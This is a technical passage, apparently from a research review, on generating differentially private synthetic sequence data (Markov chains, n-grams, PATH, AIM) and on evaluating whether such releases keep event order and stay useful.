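AIM would easily find this rule if the workload included triples. The table has only eight cells, so with 100,000 runs and the noise level above, the current model's error of 100,000 far exceeds the expected noise error of about 1,200. But similar rules can involve any number of columns. If the last fact depends in this way on three earlier ones, every table of three columns looks random, and the generator needs the right table of four. With 90 columns, there are more than 2.5 million four-column tables.

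### Mixing different types of user

Rosenblatt and colleagues prove a similar result for people's histories. They consider a generator that matches the real frequencies for every pair of neighbouring steps and otherwise takes the maximum-entropy distribution. For some datasets of three-step histories, this generator gives positive probability to histories that no real person has.

The proof uses two equally common types of user. Type A always has the history (α, γ, α), and type B always has (β, γ, β). The tables for neighbouring steps show that α and β each lead to γ, and that γ leads to α half the time and to β half the time. They do not show which users go where. Under the fitted model, the third step depends only on the second, so the mixed history (α, γ, β) has probability

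$$\tfrac12\times 1\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14 .$$

The other mixture, (β, γ, α), is equally likely, so half of the synthetic people belong to neither type.

With longer windows, the same problem occurs over longer distances. If the generator measures every window of $k$ consecutive steps and $k-1$ copies of γ separate the first event from the last, no window contains both events, so the model still mixes the types. No developer could measure windows long enough to span a run of 200 steps.

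The proposition shows only that this can happen. If each step depends only on the one before it, tables of neighbouring steps contain everything the generator needs. But the proposition allows the generator to match whole steps, with all their attributes together, and the 81 pairs in the flattened hospital data contain much less. They do not even record whether a high heart rate at one step tends to go with low blood pressure at the next. Rosenblatt and colleagues propose a privately fine-tuned language model, PATH, as an alternative, and in their tests it preserved the order of events better.

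### A limit on computation

So far the difficulty has been choosing which tables to measure and how much noise to add. Even a generator with modest aims can also have trouble finding records that fit the tables. In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, Ullman and Vadhan (2020) proved the theoretical limit on two-column tables that Ding and colleagues cite.

Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no differentially private generator whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of columns can keep the error on all two-column marginals below a certain fixed level for every dataset of yes-or-no columns.

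The proof builds a dataset whose rows are messages with valid digital signatures, encoded so that anyone can check a signature through many small tests, each on a few columns. Synthetic data that preserved the small tables would contain rows that pass most of these tests, and such rows can be decoded into signed messages. If a decoded message came from the original data, the algorithm has exposed someone's record. If it is new, the algorithm has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out for any fast algorithm.

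The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- It does not apply to publishing the tables themselves. A developer can quickly add noise to every two-column table and release the numbers. The difficulty comes from requiring complete artificial records that agree with all of them.
- It allows slow algorithms. An earlier method solves the problem in time that grows exponentially with the number of columns, which is practical when there are few.
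- It concerns the worst case, and real logs are not collections of specially encoded signatures.
- It concerns all pairs at once. A developer who needs only some of them may escape it.

*Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms whose running time grows exponentially only with the *treewidth* of the chosen questions, a measure of how much those questions interconnect the columns. Questions about adjacent pairs in a chain of columns have treewidth 1, while questions about all pairs of 90 columns have treewidth 89. Low treewidth also allows smaller errors, although the error still has to grow with the number of columns.

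### Can the developer just measure the right tables?

For some tasks, the developer can simply choose to preserve the marginals that matter. Suppose researchers want to know whether agents still follow an opening instruction late in a run, and the log has one column per step. The developer can add one table for each later step, pairing it with the instruction. A run of 200 steps needs 199 extra tables, and the treewidth rises only from 1 to 2.

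An even simpler solution is to add a column before fitting to record whether each run contained a violation. A single-column table then preserves the violation rate, up to noise. The developer could also copy the instruction into every step, so that pairs of adjacent steps preserve it, but small errors would build up. If noise flips the copied instruction in 0.1% of runs at each step, the copy will be wrong in about 16% of runs after 200 steps.

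AIM's results support choosing a narrow purpose for the synthetic data. McKenna and colleagues compared its error with the error from drawing a random sample of the real records. At ε = 10, the median result for all three-column tables was as accurate as a sample 37% the size of the original data. This rose to 62% when the workload contained only three-column tables that included one target column, and to 85% for 256 such tables concentrated on a few columns. At ε = 1 the figures were 13%, 15% and 21%, so a narrow purpose helped much less when the privacy limit was stricter. These datasets had 9 to 16 columns, far fewer than a flattened log.

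The objection holds only if someone knows the task in advance and the task depends on few relations. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that data tailored to one workload may perform poorly on other questions. As a partial remedy, they suggest a broad workload, such as all three-column tables, but for 90 columns that again means including all the 117,480 triples. AIM can provide error bounds for the tables in its workload without using more of the budget, but not for other tables. A researcher who asks a new question therefore gets no warning if the answer is unreliable.

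Many researchers also want to train a prediction model on the data, and it may be unclear which tables that model needs. McKenna and colleagues list this as an open problem.

A developer can also forbid combinations known to be impossible, which McKenna and colleagues call structural zeros. In their test on records of fire department incidents, they ruled out 2,696 combinations, such as a postcode paired with the wrong city. This reduced the error at most privacy levels. In the agent example, the developer could remove the invented violations by ruling out going online when the task forbids it. But the developer would have to know, without looking at the private log, that the agent never does this, and outsiders who wanted to check whether the agent obeys would find only the developer's assumption that it does.

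Safety researchers often look for dependencies that nobody expected. An agent might behave differently because of a file it read 50 steps earlier, or because of the combination of two harmless-looking messages. The developer has to suspect the connection to know which table to put in the workload. Otherwise, AIM can find it only if the table is small enough and the pattern is strong enough to stand out from the noise.

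## Can a private generator learn the order of events?

A private generator can learn part of the order of events if it models which events tend to follow which. The simplest way is to count how often each event follows another and add noise to the counts. This preserves common short patterns but loses anything that depends on earlier events. Language models fine-tuned under differential privacy can use much more of the history. In early tests on short histories, they have beaten generators based on marginals, but their output still differs greatly from the real data.

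### Counting what comes next

In a first-order *Markov chain*, the next event depends only on the current one. To build a private version, the developer cuts each person's history at a fixed length, adds a start and an end marker, and counts every transition from one event to the next. The developer then adds noise to these counts, sets any negative ones to zero and converts them into probabilities. To produce a synthetic history, the generator draws a first event, then repeatedly draws the next event using the probabilities for the current one, until it draws the end marker.

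Every possible transition needs noise, even if it never occurred. If the developer published only the transitions that did occur, a rare one would reveal that somebody had made it.

The noise also has to be large enough to hide everything one person contributes. Someone with 200 events contributes 199 transitions (not counting the markers), which could all be the same. At ε = 1, each count therefore needs Laplace noise of scale 199.

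For example, one of the sets of exercise records that Meng and colleagues used has 346,860 events, at most 512 different items and at most 200 events per student.

| What each event records | Possible events | Possible transitions | Average count per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 512 | 262,144 | 1.3 |
| Item, and whether the answer was right | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.33 |

The noise scale is about 150 times the average count in the first row and 600 times in the second. Some transitions are much more common than average and might still be detectable, but false transitions in the empty cells would far outnumber them. An average item has 677 real transitions spread over 512 possible successors. Once the developer sets negative counts to zero, the noise adds about 51,000 false transitions to those 677, so a synthetic student's next exercise is almost random.

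If the developer counts each student at most once per distinct transition and uses Gaussian noise with δ at one in a million, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 281 to about 64. That is still almost 50 times the average count in the first row. Merging the 512 items into 20 topics works much better because it leaves only 400 possible transitions, with an average count of 867, but researchers can no longer see which exercise came next.

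### What a first-order chain loses

Suppose a coding agent always gives up after exactly three failed tests, making one edit between each failure and the next test. In each run, two failures are followed by an edit and one by the end of the run. A first-order chain fitted to these runs therefore ends a run after any failure with probability one third. A third of its synthetic runs end after the first failure, and 30% continue past the third. Only 15% end after the third failure, where every real run ends.

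The chain could reproduce the rule if it conditioned on the last four events instead of one. The developer could also add a failure counter to each event, but would have to suspect the rule first. The generator in Rosenblatt and colleagues' proof has the same weakness as a first-order chain. It matched only neighbouring steps, so it mixed two types of user.

*Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling* (2026) bounds how far the privacy noise can shift the share of time a chain spends in each state over the long run. The bound can help a developer choose a privacy budget, but it is a weak check on order, because a chain that strictly alternates between two states and one that picks each state by coin toss both spend half their time in each.

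### Longer windows

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive events. Chen, Acs and Castelluccia (2012), in *Differentially Private Sequential Data Publication via Variable-Length N-Grams*, used n-grams of different lengths to keep more of the order. They give a small example of the benefit with eight sequences of three items, in which the pattern 3, 1, 2, 3 occurs twice. An estimate from pairs multiplies the number of times that 3 leads to 1, which is four, by the probabilities of the next two steps:

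$$4\times 0.4\times 0.67\approx 1.07 .$$

An estimate from triples starts with the two occurrences of 3, 1, 2. Both are followed by 3, so the estimate is exactly 2.

Longer n-grams are rarer, so noise distorts them more. Chen and colleagues therefore let the data determine the length. Their algorithm starts with noisy counts of single items and extends an n-gram by one event only if its noisy count exceeds the threshold

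$$\theta=\frac{\ell_{\max}\,\ln(|I|/2)}{\varepsilon'},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the cap on each person's history, $|I|$ is the number of different items and ε′ is the budget for the current count. At this threshold, an n-gram that never occurred leads on average to at most one false extension, which stops false patterns from multiplying. The algorithm finally joins overlapping n-grams into complete synthetic sequences.

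They tested it on 1.2 million sequences of stations from Montreal's public transport system and on the MSNBC browsing sequences, capping histories at 20 events and n-grams at five. At ε = 1, the synthetic data contained 98 of the 100 most frequent station patterns and 97 of the 100 most frequent browsing patterns. At ε = 0.1, it still contained 91 and 94, respectively. But these conditions were favourable, because the average sequence had only six or seven events and the algorithm is designed to keep frequent short patterns.

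If the algorithm splits ε = 1 evenly over five lengths, the threshold is about 510 for the Montreal data and about 5,500 for the exercise records, with their 512 items and a cap of 200. The average item in the exercise records occurs only 677 times, so the algorithm would extend few items, if any, and the synthetic data would contain almost no information about order.

Later methods improved on these results. *PrivTree* (2016) modelled sequences more accurately. The survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) reports that DPT, which generates location histories using several map grids at once, largely outperformed the n-gram approach. *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction* (2021) applies n-grams to text and protects everything a user wrote, but it aims to publish as many phrases as possible, not to generate synthetic documents.

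In *PrivTrace*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sought a compromise between short and long windows for location histories. They argue that first-order chains keep too little information, while the longer windows in DPT require too much noise. A chain that looks back $k$ steps over $m$ places needs $m^{k+1}$ probabilities, which is 8.1 billion for 300 places and three steps. In their experience, the extra noise starts to outweigh the extra information when the chain looks back three steps instead of two.

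PrivTrace therefore fits both a first-order and a second-order chain and chooses between them at every step. It uses the first-order chain if the current place has too few recorded departures to stand out from the noise, or if one next place is at least five times as common as any other. Otherwise it uses the second-order chain. In most tests, PrivTrace's error was at most half that of either DPT or AdaTrace, an earlier generator based mainly on a first-order chain. All three methods did worse on long trajectories than on short ones.

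### Protecting a trip or a person

PrivTrace keeps its noise low by dividing each trajectory's transition counts by the trajectory's length. Every trajectory then has the same total weight, and the noise no longer grows with the number of steps. But each step of a long trajectory counts for less. In an agent log, a 200-step run would weigh the same as a five-step run, so behaviour that appears only late in long runs would almost vanish.

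The guarantee also covers one trajectory, which may be much less than one person's data. For one of their datasets, Wang and colleagues sampled 200,000 trips from 1.7 million made by 442 taxis. The sample has about 450 trips per taxi, so under group privacy ε = 1 for a trip becomes roughly ε = 450 for an average taxi. This gives the driver practically no protection, although a passenger who took only one trip still gets the full ε = 1 guarantee.

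Recent work still uses similar statistics, and sometimes protects an even smaller unit. *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates routes from noisy starting points, lengths and transitions between road segments. Each driver's device adds the noise before sending anything, so drivers don't need to trust a central server with their raw data. For each transition, however, the device discloses the current road segment and protects only the choice of the next one. Anyone who can link a driver's successive reports could read most of the route from the disclosed segments.

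Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah (2026), in *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains*, worked out how much more data it takes to protect a whole history. Let $S$ be the number of possible events, $T$ the length of each history, α the permitted error in the probabilities for each current event, and $\pi_{\min}$ the long-run share of the rarest event. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of people needed to overcome the privacy noise is

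$$\frac{S}{\varepsilon\alpha\,\pi_{\min}T}\ \text{ for single events,}\qquad \frac{S^{3/2}}{\varepsilon\alpha\sqrt{\pi_{\min}T}}\ \text{ for whole histories.}$$

If all events are equally common, then $\pi_{\min}=1/S$ and the two expressions become $S^2/(\varepsilon\alpha T)$ and $S^2/(\varepsilon\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Protecting whole histories therefore takes about $\sqrt{T}$ times as many people, or about 14 times as many for histories of 200 events.

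Longer histories still help under Gupta and colleagues' assumption that everyone follows the same Markov chain, because people's individual transition tables become more alike as their histories grow. The algorithm checks privately that the tables are close together, then adds only enough noise to hide one person within the cluster. Adding noise in proportion to the length of the history would lose this advantage.

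Both conditions are hard to meet. Real users have different habits, so their tables may not cluster however long their histories are. Each history must also be long enough to include every possible event many times, and a history of 200 events can't include 512 different items even once. If the conditions fail, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the accuracy guarantee does not.

### Adding noise to training instead

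A neural network needs no table of transitions. Its training repeatedly computes a *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each of the network's parameters to reduce its error on some examples. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, adds noise to these adjustments. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Time Series Synthesis via Public Knowledge Distillation*, set out the procedure:

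1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, so that no example can have more than a fixed influence.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by $B$.
5. Adjust the parameters using the result, and repeat.

The noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

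Each repetition uses some of the privacy budget, and the developer chooses σ so that the total stays within ε and δ.

The number of possible histories does not affect the noise, so the network can learn from long sequences that would be too rare to be useful in a table. But every trainable parameter receives noise, so it helps to start from a model pretrained on public data and train only a small set of additional parameters.

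The procedure protects one training example. If a person's history supplies many examples, the developer has to limit the person's total influence in another way.

### How PATH works

Rosenblatt and colleagues propose PATH, a method that applies DP-SGD to a language model and protects each person's entire table of events. They write each table as text, with the column names first, then one numbered row per event. They then fine-tune the one-billion and four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

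Each person supplies exactly one training example per epoch (one pass through the data). The method cuts the person's history at a random point and trains the model to produce the rows after the cut from the rows before it. The cut changes each epoch, so the model learns to continue histories from many points.

The model writes a synthetic history one row at a time, using the column names and all the rows it has already written. The software checks each row and abandons the rest of the table if the row is unusable, for example if it has a word where a number belongs. Generation uses no privacy budget, so PATH can produce far more tables than it needs.

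A private selection step then chooses among the synthetic tables. A separate model turns every real and synthetic table into a list of numbers that represents its content. Each real table counts as a vote for its ten nearest synthetic neighbours, the software adds noise to the votes, and the tables with the most votes go into the release. This step does use the private data, so Rosenblatt and colleagues reserve part of the privacy budget for it, for example 0.5 out of a total ε of 2.

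### How much order PATH preserves

The main test used the vital signs of 102,864 hospital patients. To measure next-step error, Rosenblatt and colleagues divided each vital sign into ranges and tabulated how often patients moved from one range to another between successive rows. The error is the size of the difference between the real and synthetic tables, averaged over the vital signs.

They also compared whole histories. For each synthetic patient, they measured the distance to the most similar real patient in the training data, stretching the time axis where necessary. They then compared the spread of these distances with the spread for real patients left out of training, which gave an error between 0 and 1. Lower is better in every column of this table, and all the private generators had ε = 2.

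| Source of the records | Next-step error | Whole-history error | Single-column error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9.7 |
| Fixed list of adjacent pairs | 0.56 | 0.80 | 8.6 |
| PATH, 1 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| PATH, 4 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.29 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 real patients | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 100 real patients | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.6 |

PATH roughly halved AIM's next-step error, even though AIM and the other marginal-based generators had a small unfair advantage. Rosenblatt and colleagues clipped those generators' extreme values using the range of the real data, which technically violates differential privacy. On whole histories, the larger PATH model came close to the real samples.

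The next-step results are still poor. The larger model's error is 24 times that of a sample of 10,000 real patients and about three times that of a sample of 100. A hospital that could get consent from 100 patients would preserve these transitions better by sharing their records, though a sample that small would miss most rare cases.

Loosening the privacy budget from ε = 0.5 to ε = 10 reduced the larger model's next-step error only from 0.38 to 0.37, so privacy noise is probably not the main obstacle in this range. The cause could be the fine-tuning set-up, the cap on each gradient or the way the model writes numbers. A run without noise would help to separate these explanations.

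Next-step error compares only neighbouring rows and treats each vital sign separately, so it can't show whether PATH preserves long-range order. Rosenblatt and colleagues ran a second test that gives better evidence. They generated artificial records from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and determines which values are likely. Because they knew the true process, they could calculate the probability of each complete synthetic history and compare it with the probabilities of real histories. These are the errors at ε = 10, where lower is again better.

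| Generator | Single-column error | Next-step error | Sequence-likelihood error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.28 | 0.48 | 319 |
| PATH, 4 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.42 | 51 |
| 10,000 histories from the true process | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

AIM was better on single columns and almost as good on neighbouring steps, but its complete histories were much less plausible. A developer who looked only at those first two measures could easily choose the wrong generator. But some of the difference in plausibility may be unrelated to order, because the likelihood also falls when values within one row do not fit together.

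The third dataset consists of service requests to New York City, such as noise complaints, grouped by property. The marginal-based generators could not handle its many columns and categories. PATH produced usable tables, but a classifier could still separate them from real ones with an AUC of about 0.95 (0.5 is guessing) at both ε = 2 and ε = 10. A high AUC does not prove that synthetic tables are useless, because a harmless formatting quirk could be enough to identify them. But the classifier used only averages over each table's rows, which don't depend on row order, so the contents of the synthetic tables also differed noticeably from those of real ones.

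The larger model was also worse than the smaller one at preserving which type of complaint follows which, with an error of 0.98 against 0.61 at ε = 2. Rosenblatt and colleagues' conclusion that larger is better therefore does not hold on every measure.

None of these tests trained a model on the synthetic data for a practical task and then tried it on real data. PATH's histories could therefore be more realistic than AIM's and still not be good enough for a particular study. The fields were also mostly numbers and fixed categories, which are much simpler than the conversations and tool outputs in AI logs.

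### Dependence on public data

Gemma's earlier training gave PATH a large advantage. Before it was trained on any private records, the model had learned from public text how tables are laid out and which heart rates are plausible. According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, DoppelGANger, an earlier neural generator of time series, lost much of the data's correlation across time when its developers trained it with DP-SGD, even at ε = 10.5.

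The private fine-tuning still mattered. Rosenblatt and colleagues gave a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only the column names and an instruction to invent a realistic patient. Its next-step error was 1.21, worse than that of any private generator.

The artificial records from the hidden Markov model are a useful check because their columns had invented drug names, so public text was no help. On these records at ε = 2, PATH's smaller model had a next-step error of 1.03, about twice AIM's 0.52. PATH's larger model had an error of 0.44, so it could learn an unfamiliar process, but its lead over AIM was much smaller than on the hospital data.

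Liu and colleagues tested another way of using public data. Their generator, Pub2Priv, creates synthetic versions of private time series using related public series. For household electricity use, these include temperatures and electricity prices. The researchers trained prediction models on synthetic data generated at ε = 1 and measured the squared error on real data.

| Private data | With public series | Without public series | AIM |
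|---|---|---|---|
| Investment portfolios | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Household electricity use | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Semiconductor imports | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.044 |

Public information roughly halved the error on the first two datasets, although the electricity result varied widely between runs. The portfolios were especially easy because they followed set trading strategies based on public share prices. As Liu and colleagues added more strategies, the public prices explained less and the predictions got worse. Without public information, their generator was no better than AIM on the portfolios.

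An AI developer can't count on as much help, because public text may describe how people usually use a chatbot or how a coding agent usually works, but it contains little about how a new system behaves. A fine-tuned generator will tend to fill gaps with typical behaviour, and privacy noise hides rare events, so the synthetic log could look convincing but leave out the surprising behaviour. The privacy guarantee also covers only the private records used in fine-tuning and selection, so it does not protect anyone whose data was already in the model's public training text.

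### The price of a long history

PATH avoids the enormous tables of long n-grams, but it still has to limit each person's influence. DP-SGD caps a patient's gradient at the same length whether it comes from four rows or 50. The random cuts let the model learn from different parts of a history during training, but they do not raise the cap. If a long history contains many separate patterns, they must share the influence that a short history can devote to one.

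The hospital test did not examine this problem closely. Half of the patients had seven rows or fewer, and Rosenblatt and colleagues excluded everyone with more than 50. The longest excluded record had 1,144. An agent run can have hundreds of steps, each with pages of text. A language model can in principle connect the last step with an instruction in the first, but it must learn to do so from noisy gradients, and a test on short records of vital signs is little evidence that it would.

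## How can one tell that a release is too degraded for its task?

The most reliable test is to run the intended task on both the synthetic and the real records and compare the results. Many evaluations instead check how closely frequencies in the synthetic records match those in the real ones, and a useless release can pass that check. Even a test on the right task can mislead unless the developer knows what score a useless release would get.

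### What the usual scores miss

*Marginal error* measures how far the frequency tables of the synthetic data differ from those of the real data. A common version, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in the two tables. It is 0 for identical tables and 1 for tables with no overlap. In a *train on synthetic, test on real* evaluation, researchers train a prediction model on the release and test it on real records. *Retention* is that model's score divided by the score of the same model trained on real records.

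In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table compares 1,000 real records with a sample with a shuffled income column, and with the output of two marginal-based generators, AIM and MST, at ε = 2. The third column of numbers shows the error in the share of high earners within groups.

| Records | One-column error | Two-column error | Group-rate error | Prediction AUC |
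|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.892 |
| Real sample, income shuffled | 0.025 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.508 |
| AIM | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.888 |
| MST | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.818 |

The shuffled sample matches the single-column frequencies as well as the real sample does, but a model trained on it predicts no better than chance. MST's AUC looks respectable, but its group rates are almost as wrong as the shuffled sample's. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it can stay high when the predicted rates are far from the true ones.

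Models trained on synthetic data can predict well even if the private data contributed nothing to it. In a smaller test, Nnona had a language model invent 300 records from the column names alone. Models trained on these records reached an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.870 for models trained on 300 real records. The language model had presumably learned from public text that education and marriage go with higher incomes, and its training data may have included this popular dataset.

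Retention has a further problem, because a worthless release can score well above zero. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) defines it for classification as a ratio of AUCs, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. By that formula, the shuffled sample in the table retains 57% of the real score. It is safer to subtract the score of a worthless release, the floor, from both numbers:

$$\text{adjusted retention}=\frac{s_{\text{synthetic}}-s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{floor}}}$$

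With the shuffled sample as the floor, AIM retains 99%. The invented records score only 0.020 below the real ones, which is about as much as scores vary from one sample to the next. With the invented records as the floor, this task therefore can't show whether a release of that size contains any information the language model didn't already have.

Averages can also hide the loss of whole groups. Nnona tried a version of the generator that left out entire subgroups but still passed every aggregate check. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on private synthetic data did worse for minority groups.

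### Four checks on educational data

Meng and colleagues built their PEARL framework to turn such measurements into a decision. They tested 96 settings, each a combination of dataset, generator, privacy budget and random seed, and approved 12.

| Dataset | Size | What the models predict | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 2,121 enrolments by 1,820 students | Course outcome | 6 |
| UCI 697 | 2,100 students | Dropout or success | 3 |
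| UCI 856 | 101 students | Performance level | 0 |
| ACT-MOOC | 121,682 clicks by 2,000 learners | Dropout | 3 |
| ASSISTments | 346,860 exercise events | Next answer | 0 |
| EdNet KT1 | 539,460 exercise events | Next answer | 0 |

A release had to pass every check that applied to its data type:

1. **Validity.** The researchers randomly shuffle the labels that say whose data was used, then run a membership inference attack. Its AUC must be within 0.10 of 0.5, since there is nothing left to detect.
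2. **Privacy.** With the true labels restored, the attack treats a record as a likely member if some synthetic record is unusually close to it. The release fails if the AUC exceeds 0.55 or if any synthetic record exactly copies a real one.
3. **Usefulness.** Models train on the release and predict real outcomes. The release fails if it omits an outcome group, such as students who withdrew, or if the models have no predictive success.
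4. **Suitability for the task.** For clickstreams, the researchers train a recurrent neural network, which reads events in order. For exercise records, they train two knowledge-tracing models.

Some tables also had a fairness check. A release failed this check if the share of withdrawing students that a model identified differed by more than 0.20 between groups.

Of the 84 rejected settings, 45 failed on privacy, 34 had missing groups or almost no predictive value, 12 failed at knowledge tracing and three had suspiciously high scores. Some failed for more than one reason. The smallest dataset, with 101 students, often lost its rare outcomes altogether.

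The nine approvals for tables are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because Meng and colleagues required only that retention be positive. The fairness limit can also reject an accurate release. The gap between socioeconomic groups in the real OULAD data was 0.261, so a perfect copy would have failed. The approved MST release had a gap of 0.182, so a researcher using it to study that inequality would underestimate it by 30%.

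The clickstream results are stronger. The approved generator, a private Markov chain, had a retention of 0.922 at ε = 1, 0.961 at ε = 5 and 0.997 at ε = 10. With the recurrent network, retention was 0.943, 0.956 and 0.978.

### Separating loss from design and loss from noise

The same type of generator failed at knowledge tracing even without privacy noise, because its design left the correctness of answers out of the sequences. Meng and colleagues also ruled out a software fault by training on resampled real sequences, which gave a macro-F1 of 0.613, about the same as training on the original sequences.

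Hay, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2015), in *Principled Evaluation of Differentially Private Algorithms using DPBench*, formalize this distinction. They call an algorithm *consistent* if its error goes to zero as ε grows without limit. An inconsistent algorithm stays biased even with no privacy constraint. For most of the algorithms they studied, multiplying the number of records by ten has the same effect on error as multiplying ε by ten. For those algorithms, a larger log therefore can't remove error caused by the design, just as a larger ε can't.

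The total loss can be split by running the generator once without noise. If $s_\infty$ is the score from that run and $s_\varepsilon$ the score at the intended privacy budget, then

$$s_{\text{real}}-s_\varepsilon=\underbrace{(s_{\text{real}}-s_\infty)}_{\text{design}}+\underbrace{(s_\infty-s_\varepsilon)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

For knowledge tracing, the whole drop from 0.61 to 0 came from design. For dropout prediction, retention rose to nearly 1 as ε increased, so most of the small loss at ε = 1 came from noise.

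Varying ε is less informative without the noise-free run. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used AIM on wearable-device data and found a marginal error of 1.806 at ε = 5 and 1.794 at ε = 50. Such a flat result suggests that noise is no longer the main problem, but a score can also be flat because the noise is overwhelming at every value tested, as it would be for a transition table with far more cells than events.

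When a score stays the same as ε changes, it helps to compare it with the score of a model that ignores the data. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of building synthetic records from noisy tables, and on their bank data two of the methods scored 0.47 at ε = 0.2, 1 and 5. In the standard bank-marketing dataset, 11.7% of customers accept an offer, and a model that always predicts refusal has a macro-F1 of 0.47. If the benchmark used that dataset and that measure, models trained on these releases did no better than one that always predicts refusal.

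Adaptive generators such as AIM measure more tables when they have a larger privacy budget, so removing the noise also changes which tables they measure. For the noise-free comparison, the developer should keep the tables chosen at the intended ε and remove the noise only from their counts. The comparison also misses losses from steps before fitting. Meng and colleagues cut sequences to 200 events before training on real or synthetic data, so their retention figures don't account for anything the later events would have added.

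The scores of exactly zero should be interpreted with caution. If 65% of answers are right, a model that always predicts "right" has a macro-F1 of 0.39, so even a model that has learned nothing about individual students should score above zero. One generator's synthetic sequences probably contained no answers to train on, and the software recorded a zero. Meng and colleagues attribute the other generator's zeros to the loss of order, but a model trained on shuffled sequences with their answers intact should also have scored above zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a missing field can ruin a release, but weak evidence about the effect of losing order.

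### How order-free data outscored real data

On the clickstreams, ordinary classifiers trained on the order-free generator's output had a retention of 1.100, and the recurrent network had 1.302. Neither figure changed across the three values of ε. Meng and colleagues called the scores artefacts of the labels and rejected the releases.

A weak baseline can produce such a ratio. Suppose 100 of 1,000 learners drop out. A model trained on real data might predict that everyone stays, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. A model trained on synthetic data with more dropouts might flag 100 learners and be right about 30, which gives 0.61. Retention is then 1.29, although the second model wrongly flags 70 learners and misses 70 of the 100 dropouts.

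This result also weakens the evidence for the approved Markov releases. The network scored well on sequences without meaningful order, so it evidently doesn't need order for this task, and its success on the Markov data does not prove that the order in that data was right. Meng and colleagues rejected the order-free releases because they knew how the generator worked. Judged by the score alone, those releases would have looked better.

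The researchers could check whether the task depends on event order by shuffling the events in each real learner's sequence, retraining the network and testing it on intact sequences. If the score barely fell, they would need another task to test whether a release preserves order.

### Why the strictest settings failed the privacy check

The 45 privacy rejections came mainly from settings with a low ε, where the guarantee is strongest. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, since attacks should get weaker as ε falls. An AUC above 0.55 is still consistent with the guarantee, which allows an expected AUC of up to 0.62 at ε = 0.5.

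Sampling error is a possible cause, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. If an attack has no information at all, its AUC on $m$ members and $n$ non-members still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}} .$$

With 50 people in each group, about what the smallest dataset allows, the standard error of the AUC is 0.058, and 19% of harmless releases would exceed 0.55 by chance. With 1,000 in each group, almost none would. Meng and colleagues also found that the AUC varied widely between seeds. In a stronger attack on OULAD data, one seed gave an AUC of 0.585, while the mean over five seeds was 0.510 and the standard deviation was 0.047.

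However, sampling error in separate tests can't explain all 45 rejections, because they make up 47% of the 96 settings. Some may share a cause. If several settings used the same split into members and non-members, one unlucky split could have made them all fail. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows that an attack looks stronger than it is when the two groups come from different populations. PEARL's validity check would not detect such a difference, because shuffling the labels also removes it. A better control would be to run the same attack on synthetic data made without either group's records.

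Two other explanations are possible. Faulty code can leak data whatever the stated ε, as Stadler and colleagues found. Also, three of the five budgets that Meng and colleagues used for tables were 2 or lower, so most rejections could occur at those budgets even if ε had no effect.

*Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also reports attack success rates that varied above and below 0.5 with no clear pattern. Their standard deviation was 0.0218, more than the 0.0158 expected from 1,000 random guesses.

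The rule against exact copies can also reject harmless releases, because a synthetic record may match a real one by coincidence. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) propose withholding some real people's records from the generator and also counting matches with those records. In a finance dataset, they found 763 matches with rare personal details such as names or account numbers, and estimated that 271 would have occurred without the person's data.

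An attack is still worth running because it can expose a bug that the proof does not cover. The developer should repeat it over several splits, as *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) does, and investigate a high average before rejecting the release. A single cut-off at 0.55 could lead a developer to choose a weaker guarantee because of a chance result.

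### Does ordinary fidelity predict usefulness over time?

In *Seq2Synth*, Kwon, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators without differential privacy on records that build up over time, such as loan payments and store sales. They ranked the generators by ordinary fidelity, which pools all records and ignores their order, and then by several measures of temporal fidelity. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

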